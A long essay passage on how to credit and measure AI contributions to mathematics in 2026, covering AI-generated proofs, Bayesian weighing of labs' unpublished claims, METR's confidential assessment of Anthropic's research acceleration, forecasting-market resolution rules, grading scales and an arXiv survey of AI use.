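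Unlike a system that depends on honest disclosure, this does not reward people for hiding their tools. But the baseline keeps changing. A model may reproduce in December what no tool could do in January, and it would be unfair to take credit away from someone who finished the work in January. Evaluators could fix the baseline at the date the paper appeared, but they would then have to keep old models available for testing.

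Reproducing a result is also easier once someone has shown that it is possible, as when Claude Fable re-proved five of OpenAI's August theorems. A test like this would give too little credit to whoever proved the result first. Giving the model only what people knew before the paper appeared would be fairer, although a newer model may already have learned the result in training.

Guo's rule applies to evaluating a paper "as a human research contribution." If a standard tool can reproduce an entire proof, the author gets no credit for that proof. The theorem may still be new, and other mathematicians can use it.

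#### Credit for checking and explaining

Terence Tao is more optimistic about the work that remains for people. According to The Decoder, he warned in his talk at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians that mathematics could go from having too few proofs to having more than people can handle. Mathematicians would then need to decide which results matter, check and explain them, and fit them into wider theories. He compared this period to the crisis over the foundations of mathematics in the early twentieth century, which left the subject stronger.

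People may not do this work. AI systems may become better at explaining proofs too, and universities have traditionally given more credit for proving theorems than for explaining them. Timothy Gowers, another Fields medalist, fears that fewer people will put in the years it takes to become experts. He thinks that in ten or twenty years there could be far more mathematics in print and no group of people who really understand it. He broadly supports the Leiden Declaration but hasn't signed it.

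Bessis explains that the traditional system worked reasonably well until recently because a mathematician who solved a famous conjecture had usually needed a new idea to do it. Institutions could reward the theorem and expect to reward the idea as well. Bessis himself made his name by solving a classical problem, but he thinks the definitions that made the solution possible were the better work. If an AI system can prove a theorem without producing an idea that people can use, rewarding the theorem no longer rewards such an idea as well.

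Trombetti (2026), in *ProofForum*, suggests separately recording who generates a proof, who finds and repairs gaps in it, and who makes it shorter and clearer. His website, also called ProofForum, is meant to make all of this work visible. Jaffe and Quinn wanted to reserve credit for whoever supplied a missing proof. With many AI results, the proof arrives first and the explanation is missing, so it makes sense to reserve credit for whoever supplies the explanation. However, a record on a website will do little for a young mathematician's career unless the people who hire her take it seriously.

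### Whether a result needs someone to credit

Someone might argue that if a machine can't deserve credit, its theorem can't be a contribution, because a contribution seems to need a contributor. The *Annals* also won't accept an AI system as an author.

The rule about authors requires a person to answer for the work, but that person doesn't have to be the one who found the mathematics. The *Annals* requires authors to identify any proof that an AI tool contributed, which would make little sense if such a proof disqualified the paper. The five papers from Axiom are evidence that other journals will publish such proofs too.

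Credit and contribution are also separate when no machine is involved. Perelman refused both a Fields Medal and the Millennium Prize, but the Poincaré conjecture remained a theorem that anyone could use. If historians discovered that someone else had written his preprints, they would have to reassign the credit, but no later paper that relied on the proof would need to change. A result is a contribution because of what it does for the people who receive it, whether or not its source deserves a reward.

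Credit still affects how much a result contributes, because people are more likely to study and explain a proof if they expect recognition for it. If a company gets all the attention for announcing a proof, they may have little to gain. Clay's rules also have this problem, because they let it reward the people who solve a problem and those whose earlier ideas made the solution possible, but don't provide for sharing the prize with someone who explains the proof afterward. Clay says such an explanation is still missing for the Riemann hypothesis.

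## Unpublished proofs as evidence of what AI can do

The Clay Mathematics Institute may never award a prize for the Riemann hypothesis, but its decision will have no bearing on how good Claude is at mathematics. A system's ability doesn't depend on who gets credit for its work or on whether a journal prints it. This suggests a short argument about proofs that stay inside a company:

1. Ability is a fact about an AI system.
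2. A system that produces a correct proof of a hard theorem has the ability to do so, whether or not anyone else reads the proof.
3. So a proof can be evidence of ability without publication.

The first premise is true as long as we state the conditions, because what a model can prove depends on how much computing it gets. OpenAI's model found most of its October proofs with a single agent, but the company used up to 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes equations.

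The second premise depends on what "produces" means. If a model repeats a proof from its training data, the proof is mainly evidence of memorization. If it completes an expert's sketch, the proof shows only that the model can fill in details. Even a proof that is entirely the model's own shows only that the model can succeed, and we would need more attempts to estimate how often it does.

With these qualifications the argument works, and a proof needs less to count as evidence of what AI can do than to count as a contribution. Nobody has to read it. If a company runs a model overnight and Lean accepts one of its proofs, an engineer who sees the theorem's name in the log the next morning has learned something about the model. Outsiders can't see the log, so they have only the company's claim. How much they should believe it depends on the company's record and on who has checked the proof.

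### How much a claim is worth

Bayes' rule is the standard way to work out how far a piece of evidence should change someone's mind. It is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 20% is the same as odds of 1 to 4, because the claim is true in one case for every four in which it is false. The rule is:

odds afterward = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

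The fraction in parentheses is the likelihood ratio. If it is close to 1, the evidence should hardly change anyone's mind.

Suppose a lab announces that its unreleased model has proved a famous conjecture. (All numbers here are invented.) Before the announcement, an assessor thought there was a 20% chance that the lab had a correct proof. She thinks a lab with a correct proof would announce it 90% of the time, and a lab without one would mistakenly announce one 15% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 90 ÷ 15 = 6, so the odds rise from 1:4 to 6:4, a probability of 60%. The table adds two ways the lab could support its claim.

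| What the assessor learns | Chance if the proof is correct | Chance if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Probability afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lab announces a proof but doesn't show it | 90% | 15% | 6 | 60% |
| After the announcement, an outside body reads the proof in confidence and confirms it | 90% | 5% | 18 | 96% |
| After the announcement, the lab releases the proof with a Lean certificate, and experts confirm the formal statement | 90% | practically 0 | enormous | practically 100% |

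The 15% depends on the lab's record. If the lab had a habit of announcing proofs too early, the assessor might use 30% instead, and the announcement alone would bring her only to 43%. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, critics had accused OpenAI of overstating GPT-5's role in solving several Erdős problems. The company later had outside mathematicians check its unit-distance proof before announcing the result in May 2026.

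The 5% figure depends on how the outside body works. It should be low for an expert who reads every line and higher for an agency that relies on a partner's briefing. Britain may have relied on such a briefing when it confirmed the withheld cryptographic weaknesses.

A certificate removes the need for an outside body only in checking whether the proof is correct. The Lean kernel would accept the same file whether a model wrote it alone or a team of mathematicians gave the model every idea, so measuring the model's ability also requires other information, such as how much help it had.

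### What an assessor needs besides the proof

#### The denominator

A lab's success rate is the number of problems it solved divided by the number it attempted. OpenAI's rate was 9.3% for its October release, compared with 45% in its earlier announcement. Leech and colleagues describe the October set as major open problems but don't say which problems the 45% covered.

Without that information, the two rates can't show whether the model got better or worse, because one unchanged model could produce both. In another invented example, a model solves 60% of easier open problems and 5% of harder ones. It would score 45% on a set in which about 73% of the problems were easier, and 9.3% on a set in which about 8% were.

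The number of tries per problem also matters. A model with a 10% chance of solving a problem on each independent try has a 34% chance of solving it at least once in four tries, and it is almost certain to succeed in a hundred. Epoch AI deals with this in its benchmark of open problems by running each model four times on every problem, with a limit of one million tokens of output per run. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

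#### How the lab chose the problems

OpenAI called its ten August results "a selection", and Willison noted that it didn't say how many other problems it had spent similar amounts on without success. The release also had no control group, and thezvi argues that OpenAI should have given its older model, Sol, the same problems and a similar budget. He quotes Elliot Glazer, who suspected that Astra was not a big step beyond Sol and that OpenAI had just made a concerted effort to get results. Comparing the models in advance would have tested this suspicion, which is harder to test now that the list is public.

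Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* points out that open problems also differ in how hard people have tried to solve them. thezvi quotes an insider who finds AI results astonishing in other people's fields but says that in their own field, the AI has merely beaten the one person who seriously tried the problem in the last decade.

#### Human help

OpenAI's attempts at the First Proof problems in February show how hard it can be to reconstruct who did what. OpenAI says that it ran the model with limited human supervision, but that staff sometimes suggested retrying a strategy. The model was also still in training. It solved two problems at first and, OpenAI estimates, at least three more as training continued, so the answers came from several versions of the model. The Stack, a technology news site, reports that the researchers didn't keep clear records of the transcripts.

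A November preprint by Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song is much more informative. It gives a faster algorithm for finding the lowest-weight set of links that connects every point in a network. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes their statement that the main ideas came entirely from OpenAI's 6.2 Astra, with minimal intellectual help from people. They name the effort settings they used and say they then verified and simplified the proof themselves. Other researchers can use the same model, so they can test whether it finds the algorithm again.

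#### Computing cost

Reports of what the August proofs cost differ by up to a factor of ten. According to the announcement that thezvi quotes, the tokens for all ten solutions cost roughly $2,000, while Willison reports just under $2,000 per solution. Neither figure includes the cost of failed attempts.

The October estimate of $100 to $1,000 per result leaves out failed attempts. OpenAI tried almost 11 problems for every one that led to a manuscript, so if failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each success cost about $1,000 to $11,000. That is still cheap for a research result, but the average doesn't apply to the most famous theorem in the release, which is about the zeta function. OpenAI says that theorem didn't come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more computing. *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson, 2026) puts the cost of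 computing for the Navier–Stokes proof at $15 million or more.

#### Closeness to existing work

According to Leech and colleagues, the zeta manuscript describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible. They also quote the mathematician Frank Calegari, who said that nobody had imagined proving such a strong result without proving the full Riemann hypothesis. The theorem is therefore strong evidence that the model can combine known methods in ways that experts had missed, but weaker evidence that it can invent new ones.

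### Published successes and withheld ones

A lab can mislead people even if every proof it publishes is correct. Suppose one lab tries 20 problems and solves 10, while another tries 1,000 similar problems and also solves 10. Each publishes only its 10 proofs. Readers see two equally impressive collections, although the first lab's model succeeds half the time and the second's succeeds 1% of the time. A lab could prevent this by posting its list of problems before it starts, or a hash of the list if it wants to keep the problems secret until later.

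Labs also hold back successes, which makes their models look weaker than they are. For example, outsiders couldn't examine OpenAI's October results until the day of the release. Anyone who had judged the model in September only by its public proofs would have badly underestimated it.

Withholding proofs also makes a lab's silence about a problem weaker evidence that it hasn't solved it. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 20% chance that a lab has solved a certain problem, and then hears nothing about it. If the lab promptly publishes 95% of its solutions, the silence should lower her estimate to about 1%. If it publishes only half of them, her estimate should fall only to about 11%.

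Publishing only successes makes a model seem more reliable than it is, while withholding successes hides the best it can do. These biases don't necessarily cancel out, since a forecaster could easily both overestimate how often a model succeeds and underestimate the hardest problem it has solved.

### The two proofs that VP differs from VNP

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of the same conjecture. If their models proved it independently, that is better evidence of what AI in general can do than one lab's success would be.

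The conjecture concerns two nearly identical formulas, the determinant and the permanent. For a grid of numbers with rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. In larger grids, both formulas multiply one number from each row and column and add up the products for every possible choice, but the determinant gives half of the products a minus sign. Computers can find the determinant of a large grid quickly because the minus signs allow shortcuts. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) explains that with the best known method for the permanent, the work keeps doubling as the grid grows.

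In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no such shortcut. VP is the class of formulas that a reasonably small number of additions and multiplications can compute, and VNP is a wider class that includes the permanent. If the classes differ, the number of steps needed for the permanent of an *n* × *n* grid grows faster than any fixed power of *n*. Aaronson gives the lower bounds that the two companies proved, which we can write as follows, where *c* is a positive constant that may differ between them:

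- Anthropic: *n*^(*c*(log *n*)^(1/3))
- OpenAI: *n*^(*c*(log *n*)^(1/4))

Both exponents grow without limit as *n* increases, so no fixed power of *n* can keep up.

#### How independent the proofs were

*黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that OpenAI posted its proof 3 hours and 47 minutes after Anthropic. OpenAI's release included a 30-page paper and about 440,000 lines of Lean. Its model had needed 17 hours to formalize the Navier–Stokes proof, so OpenAI is very unlikely to have started after seeing Anthropic's paper. It probably already had a finished proof and released it once Anthropic had published.

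OpenAI says it had the result on 6 November, but it has shown no evidence for that date. If it had posted a hash of the proof that day, anyone could now check the claim. The company says it will leave the question of priority to mathematicians.

The two models' starting points were less independent. Anthropic's paper cites more than a hundred works, including an OpenAI manuscript. OpenAI had also published weaker lower bounds for the permanent among its August results, so both models could build on those bounds and on decades of human research.

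Opinions differ about how similar the proofs are. Aaronson, who said a day later that he understood little of them so far, thought the techniques looked alike. Both seem to compress a computation and then use diagonalization, an old method of constructing something that differs from every item on a list. 新智元 says the proofs take different routes, while 张 (2026) reports in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* that they share some ideas but differ at key steps.

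The theorems differ too. OpenAI's paper also covers circuits that only approximate the permanent, though its Lean code doesn't. Anthropic's 70-page paper covers every field, including those in which 1 + 1 = 0, according to Faisal (2026) in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*. Addition and subtraction are the same in those fields, so the permanent equals the determinant and the proof has to use a different formula.

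The most likely explanation is that the two models searched separately but started from much the same literature. Both proofs have Lean certificates, so this overlap doesn't cast doubt on the theorem. The second proof adds less to the evidence about AI, though, because once one leading model has solved a problem from public sources, it is less surprising that another can. The two proofs are good evidence that the ability isn't limited to one company's models, but they don't count as two unrelated successes.

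Anthropic says its researchers helped only with the presentation. If we trust the company, we know how much human help its model had. Neither company has said how long its model ran.

Aaronson's reaction shows a good way to use such evidence. 新智元 reports that, in an interview days before the releases, he said he would be more confident that AI might soon settle P versus NP if he saw a proof that the permanent needs more than polynomially many steps. Because he named the test in advance, he couldn't adjust it afterward to fit his mood. The same theorem raised his confidence that P differs from NP only from 95% to 96%, or from odds of 19 to 1 to odds of 24 to 1, a likelihood ratio of about 1.3.

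### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has published the most detailed example of an outside body confirming something under confidentiality. It examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They conducted about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

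METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement, which combines scores from many benchmarks, gave 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

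METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't check most of the reasoning behind the assessment. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

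The assessment still deserves considerable weight, partly because METR has disagreed with Anthropic before, and approval is stronger evidence when it comes from an evaluator that sometimes withholds it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR criticized Anthropic for relying on a staff survey with too few people and poorly framed questions.

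METR could also compare what Anthropic said in public with what it said in private. Anthropic said publicly in its August report that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In the private version, Anthropic also called it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders would have had difficulty learning this any other way.

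Confidential checking works less well here than for a proof, where two competent referees should eventually agree on whether it is right. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. A second evaluator with the same access might reasonably arrive at 1.5 or 2.5, so the figure of two is best treated as a well-informed estimate by people with a good record. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that the estimate led many people to expect faster progress, so evidence that most people can't see is already affecting forecasts.

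### Research that is harder to check

A skeptic could still object that proofs are a special case. A computer can check a formal proof, so a model can try thousands of ideas and keep one that passes, and a company can train the model on the results of those checks. No program can check a historian's interpretation of a document this way. Success in mathematics might therefore be weak evidence that AI can do research in other fields.

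One reply is that many other tasks have good checks too. thezvi makes this point about AI research: "If you speed something up, you know you sped it up." This is convincing for making code run faster, where a test may take minutes, but less so for a new training method, which may look good in a small experiment and fail in a large one weeks later.

Another reply is that companies also train models on things a computer can't check. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, an interview about the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, three OpenAI researchers say they used general training methods for hard-to-verify tasks instead of formal verification. Their model also answered that it couldn't solve the sixth problem, and researchers in any field need to know when they are stuck. But experts can mark an olympiad solution against a known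 answer, which they can't do for most research.

The October release supports the skeptic. The model that proved the theorems also wrote the manuscripts, and readers found many of them hard to follow, with too few citations. No program can check whether an explanation is clear or whether an author has credited the right people, and the model did much worse at both than at proving theorems. METR also limited its main estimate to well-specified tasks.

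The objection is therefore right that the evidence is limited, but it gives no reason to doubt the ability that the proofs do show. They are strong evidence about what AI can do in other work with a clear goal and a quick test, such as designing a faster algorithm, but much weaker evidence about whether it can choose a research question or interpret a messy experiment. To test those abilities, an assessor has to give a model such tasks and pay experts to judge the results, which takes far longer than checking a proof in Lean.

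## How forecasts and progress measures should count mathematical output

Forecasters can't pay experts to judge every AI result, so they usually settle a question with a rule written in advance. The question might resolve when a journal publishes a proof or when the Lean proof checker accepts one. Depending on the rule, the same proof from 2026 can settle a question immediately or leave it open for years.

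### The bet between Litt and Besiroglu

In March 2025 Daniel Litt complained on social media about inflated predictions of what AI would soon do. The discussion that followed led to a bet with Tamay Besiroglu, an AI researcher and entrepreneur. Besiroglu (2025), in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*, set out the terms on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on forecasts:

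- By March 2030, the best AI models must be able to write number theory papers as good as those the *Annals of Mathematics* published in 2025.
- The models must do new research on their own, without detailed mathematical guidance.
- Running them can cost at most $100,000 per paper.
- Litt decides who has won.

Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* reports that Besiroglu staked $250 against Litt's $750. At those odds, the bet was worth taking for Besiroglu if he thought he had more than a 25% chance of winning.

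The terms of the bet concern the quality of the papers, not where they appear, so the *Annals* didn't have to accept any of them. Litt wrote in the comments that he understood the bet to be about a repeatable ability, but that he would probably make an exception for one extraordinary result, such as an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis on its own.

In February 2026, Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) quoted Litt as saying that he now expected to lose his bet. He conceded in early August, days after OpenAI announced Astra's ten results and more than three years before the deadline. But he told Be Giant that the event he had bet against "still has not happened", though he expected it very soon. His concession was therefore a forecast, and August 2026 is too early a date for AI reaching the standard of the *Annals*, at least in the judge's opinion.

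The standard was also less informative than Litt had expected. He had assumed that a model able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them, but he now thinks the models' best work covers only a small part of what mathematicians do. The terms didn't cover that case. Litt had said he would lean toward paying Besiroglu if the outcome was unclear, which was generous, but another judge could reasonably have made Besiroglu wait for a broader range of papers.

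### How forecasting questions define a solution

Public forecasting questions also differ in what evidence they require. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) and Manifold's *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* both normally require peer review. Manifold's *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?* relies on mathematicians' general opinion. Another Manifold question requires a Lean proof, and an older one accepted preprints.

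| Question | What has to happen | Date that counts | Forecast or result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus: an AI working independently settles a Millennium problem | A peer-reviewed mathematics journal publishes the proof | Journal publication | Median of December 2035, as of June 2026 |
| Manifold: the year AI solves a Millennium problem | A peer-reviewed paper appears, or Clay accepts the solution | First public version of the paper | 31% for 2025–2029 at one point |
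| Manifold: AI solves one of 129 conjectures | Most of the mathematical community accepts the proof | First public version | 29% for before 2027 at one point |
| Manifold: which theorems have Lean proofs by the end of 2028 | The Lean community accepts a complete proof | Deadline of 31 December 2028 | 24% for the classification of finite simple groups at one point |
| Manifold: AI solves a Millennium problem by June 2025 | At least two reputable papers, which can be preprints, show it | Deadline of 30 June 2025 | Resolved no |

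OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof shows how much the choice of date matters. Suppose a journal publishes the proof in September 2028. Metaculus would date the solution to 2028. Manifold would use the journal's decision to confirm the result but date it to 2026, when OpenAI released its manuscript. Manifold's rule is better for measuring AI progress because it leaves out the time that refereeing takes.

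The two questions also require the AI to work alone. Manifold allows people to set up the system and check the formatting, but not to add any logical steps or insights. OpenAI's agents may well meet that condition. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis probably doesn't, although it solved the more famous problem. Mowshowitz quotes a note in which Alpöge says that he chose the two ideas to combine and guided the work to the right setting, and that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line."

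Forecasters may also be unsure which Navier–Stokes proof to judge. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger solution on 20 November. If a journal publishes theirs first, forecasters will have to decide whether they can learn anything about an AI working independently from a paper with two human collaborators.

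#### Conditions that measure something else

Manifold's *Will an AI solve any important mathematical conjecture before January 1st, 2030?* has the most elaborate conditions. A journal with an impact factor of at least 1.0 must publish the solution, and nobody may retract or refute it within six months. The article must credit the AI with the decisive idea. That idea must also fit in a summary of 5,000 words and 2,000 symbols from which a specialist from a few years earlier could probably have finished the proof within a year. Traders put the chance at 71% in July 2025.

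The summary condition is a clever test of whether an AI has had an idea that people can use, which is close to what Thurston cared about. But an argument tens of thousands of pages long could fail it even if every mathematician accepted the theorem, so it doesn't work well for judging whether an AI has solved a conjecture. The impact factor is harder to defend, because many respectable mathematics journals score below 1.

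Other questions depend almost entirely on institutional policy. Metaculus' *When will a computer program be listed as an author* is about authorship in the *Annals* and had a median forecast of May 2030 in January 2025. The *Annals* now requires human authors, so the question could stay unresolved even if AI proved every theorem in the journal. At the other extreme, Manifold's *Will Terence Tao publish a Math paper* has resolved yes, because it only required Tao to acknowledge in a paper that AI had solved some result.

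Manifold's *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?* counts only public proofs and treats the earliest release as the first proof. This is the only rule outsiders can apply, but the first to release a proof may not have been the first to find it. Under the same rule, Anthropic would count as the first to prove that VP differs from VNP because it released its proof less than four hours before OpenAI did, even if OpenAI had its proof on 6 November.

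#### Forecasts made before the proofs appeared

In November 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) put the chance at 38%. A related Metaculus forecast put a solution to the Riemann hypothesis in December 2059. Mowshowitz reports that a Metaculus forecast had moved to about 2035 by the week of the announcement. He adds that this is slightly unfair to the forecasters, since many people don't update their old predictions.

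He also describes a forecast by Claude, which gave the hypothesis a 0.05% chance of being proved within about 40 days. Its worst flaw was that it didn't account for why someone might be asking. Alpöge's timeline of the work ends on 16 November, four days before he told the public, so anyone who forecast during those days whether AI would prove the hypothesis was forecasting something that had already happened. When a question suddenly becomes popular, forecasters who know that companies hold unpublished results should allow for the possibility that it has already been answered.

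After the announcement, a real-money market's odds that someone would resolve P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% in about a week. Mowshowitz calls this an overreaction but thinks 5% was too low.

### The delay that a journal adds

Requiring journal publication adds an unpredictable delay because refereeing times vary so much. The *Annals* accepted Yitang Zhang's theorem on gaps between primes about five weeks after he submitted it in April 2013, but didn't print it until 2014. Maryna Viazovska posted her solution to the sphere-packing problem in eight dimensions in March 2016, and the journal published it in 2017. Thomas Hales announced his proof of the Kepler conjecture in 1998, and the journal published it in 2005. These papers got unusual attention, so they are a poor guide to average refereeing times, but AI proofs of famous conjectures will get unusual attention too.

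A delay of that size can change how a forecasting question with a deadline resolves. The Riemann hypothesis proof became public in November 2026. If Alpöge wrote a conventional paper immediately and a journal took a little over three years to publish it, the paper would miss Manifold's 1 January 2030 deadline for important conjectures, even though the Lean community confirmed the theorem in a day.

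Mathematicians are already using Lean to get around the wait. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) observed in September that Lean had become a time-stamp for claiming a theorem before writing it up in an explainable way, and that Buckmaster held back one result because Lean had not yet verified it. Forecasters can use the same time-stamp, but it records when the proof passed the check, which may be weeks after someone found it.

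### Five scores for the October release

OpenAI's release of 6 October gets very different scores under different rules:

| Rule | Arithmetic | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Papers published in journals on the day of release | None | 0 |
| Problems with a full Lean certificate | 42% of 372 | about 156 |
| Problems that OpenAI claimed to have solved fully | 63% of 372 | about 234 |
| Problems with a full or special-case solution | 90% of 372 | about 335 |
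| Manuscripts | All of them | 722 |

The figure of 156 is the least certain. The 42% that Leech and colleagues give matches OpenAI's count of manuscripts, so the figure is based on the assumption that certificates were as common among problems as among manuscripts. It is an estimate rather than a count of known problems.

Counting journal papers rewards patience and good writing. It protects a forecaster from false claims, but on the day of the release it would have given OpenAI the same score as a company that had done nothing. A company could also raise its score by submitting many safe, minor theorems and keeping its most difficult proofs out of the journals' slow review process.

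Counting certificates gives no credit to flawed proofs, which makes it the best of the five measures for anyone worried about correctness. But it favors work in subjects that Mathlib covers well. A company could also raise its score by formalizing a corollary and listing it under the name of the main conjecture. OpenAI's code for Lech's conjecture proves only a corollary, so a careless scorer would have counted the conjecture as solved even if no one had tried to mislead them.

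If claimed solutions count, the score depends partly on how willing the company is to make claims, since an unchecked claim counts as much as a certified one. Including special cases makes this worse, because almost any conjecture has an easy special case. A company could get credit for an important problem by proving a part of it that nobody was stuck on.

The number of manuscripts is the easiest measure to inflate. An author who moves two lemmas from a paper into separate manuscripts triples the count without proving anything new. OpenAI may have had good reasons to average nearly two manuscripts per problem, because short papers can be easier to cite and check, but the count can still mislead readers. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) describes the release as 722 manuscripts that each solved a well-known and important open problem. OpenAI claimed about a third as many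 full solutions.

Weighting each claim by its probability of being correct gives a better estimate than any of the five. If certificates were spread evenly, about 98 of the 234 full solutions had one. Counting each of the other 136 as 0.8 of a solution gives a total of about 207, and counting each as 0.5 gives 166. The range is wide because nobody has graded a random sample of the unchecked manuscripts.

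Even a perfect count of problems would depend on which problems people chose to count. Litt said in August that some people ask a model to pick conjectures, resolve them and check the work, and can produce several short, correct papers a day. He compared this to playing a slot machine. A person could also pose a conjecture after a model has found the proof, then announce that AI has solved an open problem.

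### Grading significance and autonomy

Unlike a count, grades can separate a famous conjecture from a question nobody had tried. Google DeepMind uses two scales for its mathematical results. One records who did the work, with H for mainly people, C for people and AI together, and A for essentially AI alone. The other has five levels: 0 (negligible novelty), 1 (minor novelty), 2 (publishable research), 3 (a major advance) and 4 (a landmark breakthrough).

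Google's first grades, from early 2026, included an A2 for a paper that its system Aletheia wrote without human intervention. The paper calculates certain constants in arithmetic geometry. A paper on independent sets, on which people and the AI worked together, got a C2. Google didn't claim any results at levels 3 or 4. It also ran Aletheia on 700 problems listed as open in a public database of Paul Erdős's questions. The system autonomously resolved four of the open questions, or about 0.6% of the 700.

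The two scales work well together because a high score on one doesn't hide a low score on the other. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis would get a C for autonomy and a 4 for significance, which describes it better than "solved by AI" or "solved by a mathematician with AI help." But Google graded its own work, and a company that wants attention has a reason to grade generously. It would be better if outsiders assigned the grades.

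Epoch AI grades the open problems in its FrontierMath collection before anyone solves them, as moderately interesting, a solid result, a major advance or a breakthrough. This protects the grade from hindsight, because people may decide after a problem is solved that it was easier or less important than they had thought. The Manifold market *Will an AI make a new breakthrough on the hardest math problems* uses the breakthrough level and generally leaves decisions about credit to Epoch. It stood at 51% for the end of 2027.

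That question can miss unpublished work. Epoch removes a problem once someone solves it, so an AI solution counts only if it comes before any human one. If a company privately solved a breakthrough problem and a mathematician published her own proof a month later, the company's solution would never be counted.

Terence Tao's public record of AI work on the Erdős problems sorts contributions by type instead of giving them a grade. It separates solutions that AI found alone from those it found with people, and new solutions from ones that turned out to be in the literature already. It lists literature searches and formalizations separately. These distinctions matter because reports that AI has "solved" an Erdős problem have sometimes meant only that it found an old paper.

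Tao hopes to do more with large collections of problems than list successes. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), he says mathematicians will be able to "solve thousands of problems at once and start doing statistical studies." For those studies, they will also need records of failed attempts, which people seldom write up.

### What the arXiv survey found

*The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (Jin, Ke and Sui, 2026) contains the largest count of AI use in mathematics. It covers all 32,944 mathematics submissions to arXiv between 1 March and 20 August 2026, and uses an AI model to find and classify authors' statements about their use of AI. Authors disclosed some use in 3,575 papers, or 11%. In 1,712 of these, about 5% of all submissions, AI had made a substantive contribution to the mathematics, such as helping to construct a proof. The rest used it for tasks such as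 language editing or coding.

The totals don't show how quickly AI use grew. The share of papers with substantive AI use was 1.4% in March, 7.3% in July and 14.1% in the first 20 days of August. A measure based on journal papers would have missed nearly all of this growth. If journals take a year to publish a paper, those published in August 2026 would mostly reflect what AI could do in August 2025.

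The figures also vary by subject. Combinatorics had the most papers with substantive use, 397 out of 3,382. Metric geometry had the highest rate, 13%, although the systems in First Proof's second round had made no progress on their one metric geometry problem. The two findings are compatible because one hard problem is weak evidence about a whole subject, and authors can choose questions on which AI does well.

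Jin and colleagues also found 717 mentions of named open problems in the papers with substantive use. They labeled 510 of them as fully resolved, 329 by proof and 181 by disproof. They warn that the labels reflect what the papers' authors wrote, and that nobody has independently checked the mathematics.

The warning is necessary. The table of the 50 oldest resolved problems begins with the Ramanujan–Nagell theorem, which Trygve Nagell proved in 1948, and includes Grothendieck's vanishing theorem, which mathematicians have used since the 1950s. The papers listed for these theorems presumably contain formalizations or new proofs, which may be useful but don't solve open problems. The table also lists the sum-product conjecture twice, because two papers disprove it, and one paper on Erdős problems fills three rows. So 510 is the number of claims, and AI helped to solve fewer open problems than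 that.

Other parts of the data also seem to need checking. The survey reports an average paper length of 1.93 pages and more than 105,000 characters, which can't both be right. Volunteers are still comparing a sample of the AI's answers with the papers. The growth in disclosed use is large enough that it would still show up despite a fair amount of misclassification, but small differences between subjects might not.

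### What public counts miss

Jin and colleagues could count only what authors disclosed. If one in three authors who made substantive use of AI didn't disclose it, the true number of papers would be about 2,570 instead of 1,712. The share of authors who disclose may also have risen over the summer, since arXiv and the journals were drawing attention to their rules, so some of the growth could come from more disclosure.

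An example from Litt shows why mathematical output is awkward to count. Three groups found very similar proofs of Feige's 1/*e* conjecture, a problem in probability, at almost the same time, and two of them said that AI had found the result. This would count as two if we count disclosed AI papers, but one if we count problems. The third group may have worked without AI or used it without saying so, and we can't tell which from the paper alone.

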